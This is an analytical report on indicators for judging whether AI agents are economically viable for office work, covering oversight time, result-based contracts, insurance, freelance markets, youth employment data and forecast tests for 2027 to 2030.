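No one publishes how much time people spend overseeing AI agents across a range of ordinary office jobs. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company's coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If staff did nothing but direct and check those agents, they would spend about 19 minutes on each hour the agents logged. Staff also do other work, so the true figure should be lower.

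But an hour logged by an agent may not equal an hour of useful human work. If half the output is unusable, each useful hour could require as much as 39 minutes of oversight. OpenAI's researchers are also unusually good at using agents.

The thresholds of ten and 30 minutes come from the 100-hour example, in which the same staff can produce four times as much at ten minutes but less than twice as much at 30. A measurement should also include overtime. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, but some of the extra time could be unrecorded checking.

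Oversight time can also fall because people get careless. The bookkeeping practice could guard against this by having someone independent redo four randomly chosen sets of books each month. If that person found no errors in a year, the practice could be fairly confident that the agents' error rate was below about 6%. It would need a much larger sample to show that the rate was below 1%.

### Contracts, insurance and renewals

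A seller that charges only for accepted work bears the cost of failed attempts. Suppose it receives $500 per accepted project and each attempt costs $159. It would lose an average of $80 per attempt at Fable 5's success rate of 15.8% and make about $48 at Fable 5.2's 41.3%. The break-even rate is 32%, so a seller could not have offered this contract profitably in July but perhaps could have in November.

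Contracts that pay for results are most informative when they cover whole projects. A seller of AI customer service agents might count a question as resolved when the customer simply gave up and closed the chat. With a whole project, such as preparing a set of accounts, the client can decide whether to accept the work, and should be able to reclaim the fee if an error turns up later.

Insurance premiums would give an outside estimate of how often agents make expensive mistakes. An insurer that accepted the café example's average loss of $40 per client a month might charge $60 for cover. For forty clients, it would collect $2,400 a month and expect to pay out $1,600. It could exclude flaws that affect every client at once, but the practice would then be exposed to the loss most likely to bankrupt it.

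The terms of the policy matter as much as the premium. If the insurer requires a person to spend three hours checking each set of books, the checks cost the practice $150 a month to prevent an average loss of $40. A low premium on those terms would be poor evidence that agents can work unsupervised.

Renewals show whether customers still want the service once the novelty and the opening discount are gone. The café account earned $95 a month, or $1,140 a year, before insurance, software and the cost of winning the client. At that rate, the average customer brings in $2,280 over two years if half of customers renew each year, and $5,700 over five years if 80% do. A firm that spends $2,000 to win each client would barely recover that money at 50%, but at 80% it would have $3,700 left per client before insurance and software.

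### Freelance platforms and outsourcing companies

Agents should affect freelance work early, because a client can try one on the next project without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published on 10 November 2026, finds that demand so far is shifting between kinds of work rather than simply declining, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers, so data from other platforms would be valuable.

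Average job budgets can also rise when agents take work away. Suppose a platform has 60 jobs at $100 and 40 at $500, for an average of $260. If agents take half of the $100 jobs, the average rises to $329, although total spending falls from $26,000 to $23,000. A useful indicator would therefore track the price and number of jobs of the same kind, such as retouching ten product photographs, and would cover several platforms in case clients have moved between them.

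The threshold for freelance spending combines the share of projects agents can do with the share of those that clients give them. If agents can do 80% of the projects in a category and clients use them for 60% of those, freelancers lose 48% of the work. At 60% and 15%, they lose 9%. Lower prices could also lead clients to commission more work, so spending might fall less even if agents did most projects.

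Outsourcing companies offer a similar test for routine office work. Klarna's case shows why employers' own headcounts are not enough, since a chatbot may replace work done by people on another company's payroll. An outsourcer's revenue could also fall because it lost a client to a rival. An outsourcer that used agents well could keep its revenue while employing far fewer people, which would mean an established company was turning into a mostly-agent firm.

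### New firms and new-business data

A single profitable firm would show that such a company can succeed, but its success might depend on an unusual founder or a niche with no competitors. Twenty profitable firms in at least three industries would be stronger evidence, though the exact number is arbitrary. Agents should do more than half of the work at each firm, with every hour that contractors and founders work included in the total. Each firm should also be profitable for a second year, which would include the first customer renewals and give rivals time to copy the firm and cut prices.

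Official statistics cannot identify such firms, because a founder with six agents and a founder with six freelancers both appear as a business without employees. They can still show whether new firms are gaining customers while hiring fewer people. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, recommends the US business employment dynamics data for tracking jobs gained and lost as workplaces open and close. These data arrive slowly, with the figures for the first quarter of 2026 due on 28 October, almost seven months after the quarter ended.

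### What employment data show so far

Young workers in occupations exposed to AI are losing ground, but the cause is in dispute. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP and employed 4.6 million of the workers it tracks in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. From then until April 2026, employment changed at these annual rates:

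| Workers | Occupations exposed to AI | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over the whole period, the rates for young workers amount to a fall of about 12% in exposed occupations and a rise of 7% in the least exposed. The gap is about 18%, close to the 19% shortfall from an August 2026 Stanford study that Faisal (2026) cites in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. The totals barely changed because workers of this age were only 7.4% of employment in the sample.

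The decline is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Stanford researchers found no clear pattern in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied American résumés and job postings, and also found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not.

Several other studies that Stanford lists cast doubt on AI as the cause:

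- In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring.
- Tucker found that some of the American trends may have begun before ChatGPT.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.
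- Johnston and Makridis found that, through 2024, employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI.

The last two findings are consistent with a problem confined to young workers, who are too few to move the totals much. The dispute about remote work is more serious, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often the ones people can do from home. If managers hire fewer beginners because they are hard to train over video, the data would show the same decline even if AI had no effect. The original Stanford study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that the pattern remained after controlling for remote work, so the two teams disagree about how much of the decline remote work explains.

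AI agents probably caused little of the decline. It began soon after November 2022, but as late as October 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The decline may instead reflect experienced staff using AI assistants to manage with fewer juniors.

Stanford's sample also leaves out new companies and those that closed, because it includes only firms that stayed in it for all five years. If a new firm run by agents put an old one out of business, neither would appear in the sample.

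Stanford tracks 12 signs that AI is causing explosive growth in the whole economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of the two strong signs was the growing share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, but that share had been rising long before AI agents. These indicators are also a very demanding test of viability, since thousands of small firms staffed mostly by AI agents could be profitable without visibly changing national growth.

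Pay data, like employment data, need careful interpretation. If companies stop hiring juniors on $50,000 and keep seniors on $100,000, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. A better measure is pay for the same job at the same level of experience.

### Popular signs that deserve little weight

#### Layoff announcements

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. Goldman's model-based estimate of the net loss in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice as many.

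The count can also be too high. A company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI that does not do their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm also tracks layoffs, said in April that the money for jobs is going to AI even where AI is not taking over the jobs themselves.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are too volatile to show a trend. Challenger counted 38,579 cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, a record, but only 1,265 in October, even though agents had not become less capable. A single announcement the size of Meta's 8,000 layoffs in May would be more than six times October's total.

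Layoffs may also be concentrated in the next recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Berger described new claims for unemployment benefits as very low in October, at 194,000 a week, but because companies may be waiting for a downturn, the absence of mass layoffs now is only weak evidence against the forecasts. Layoffs during a recession would be equally hard to interpret, because weak sales would cause many of them.

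A more informative measure is how long people take to find work after losing a job to AI. Goldman finds that they take about five weeks longer, and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). If agents were taking over whole occupations, that delay should grow, because other employers would no longer need the same skills.

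#### Revenue per employee

Revenue per hour of human work, including work done by outside companies, is a better measure than revenue per employee for comparing these companies with ordinary firms. A firm with two founders, $2 million in sales and no other staff has revenue of $1 million per employee. But if the founders work 4,000 hours between them and the firm pays an outside company for another 30,000, its revenue is about $59 per hour of human work. It would be better still to first subtract what the firm pays for goods, AI models and advertising, since a reseller can have very large sales and add little value.

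#### Sales that investors subsidize

A profit after all model costs, together with renewals at full price, would be much better evidence of viability than sales growth. A firm can grow quickly by charging $100 for work that costs it $150, as long as investors cover the difference. Investors have plenty of money to do so, because global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

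If investors are subsidizing token prices too, a firm can test how much it depends on the subsidy by recalculating its profit at higher prices. In the 100-hour example with ten minutes of oversight, doubling the cost of the agents would reduce the saving from $3,300 to $2,850, so the firm would survive, though one whose model costs are closer to its revenue might not.

#### Scores from AI judges

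The automated judge for freelance projects overstated the success of newer agents by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety points out that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval had a milder version of this problem, agreeing with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. People should therefore judge at least a random sample of the work before anyone uses an AI judge's scores to estimate costs.

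### Tests for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The fast column below assumes that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives around the end of 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers fairly likely, and that companies adopt it quickly. The slow column assumes that agents keep improving but need a lot of supervision, and that most companies change gradually. The forecasters did not make the specific predictions in these columns.

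| By the end of | Fast forecasts imply | Slow forecasts imply |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Automation rate above 80%; oversight below 10 minutes per agent-hour in several kinds of office work; accepted work at less than half the human price | Automation rate below 60%; oversight above 30 minutes in most work outside software |
| 2028 | Freelance spending down by half in the categories that suit agents; contracts paid by result for whole projects; insurance without a human check of every piece; most customers renewing at full price | Freelance spending down by less than 10%; sellers charging mainly for usage; insurers excluding agents' errors or requiring full human checks |
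| 2030 | At least 20 profitable mostly-agent firms in three industries; such firms holding 1% of at least one market; employment in remote jobs down by 10% from 2026, including among experienced workers | A few profitable firms in unusual niches; employment in remote jobs up by about 4% |

The slow figure for employment in 2030 assumes that the occupations most exposed to AI keep growing at the current 1.1% a year. The fast figure, a 10% fall in remote jobs by 2030, is modest compared with Goldman's estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers. If all of those workers were among the 37% who can do their jobs from home, about a quarter of remote jobs would disappear. The fast figure is less than half of that, to allow time for companies to adapt. The 1% market share is low because even fast-growing new firms usually take years to gain a large market share.

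No single result will settle the argument, because even the forecasters who expect fast progress are unsure of their dates. Suppose someone considers the fast and slow views equally likely, and gives agents a 70% chance of meeting the 2027 test if the fast view is right and a 20% chance if the slow one is. That person should raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to 78% if agents meet the test, and lower it to 27% if they don't.

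The results will be more informative together than separately. If agents meet the 2027 test but freelance markets have changed little by 2028, the forecasters will have been right about the technology but wrong about how quickly companies use it. That result would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If automation rates stall below 60%, the problem will be the agents themselves. If remote employment falls by 2030 but no new companies staffed mostly by agents have appeared, established companies will probably have taken the gains by not replacing people who leave.

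A recession before 2030 would make the employment test unreliable on its own. It would then be fairer to compare the occupations most and least exposed to AI, during the downturn and after it. If output recovered but jobs in the most exposed occupations did not, agents would be a more likely explanation than weak demand. The new-business figures will also be late, with those for the last quarter of 2030 due around the end of July 2031 at the current pace of publication.
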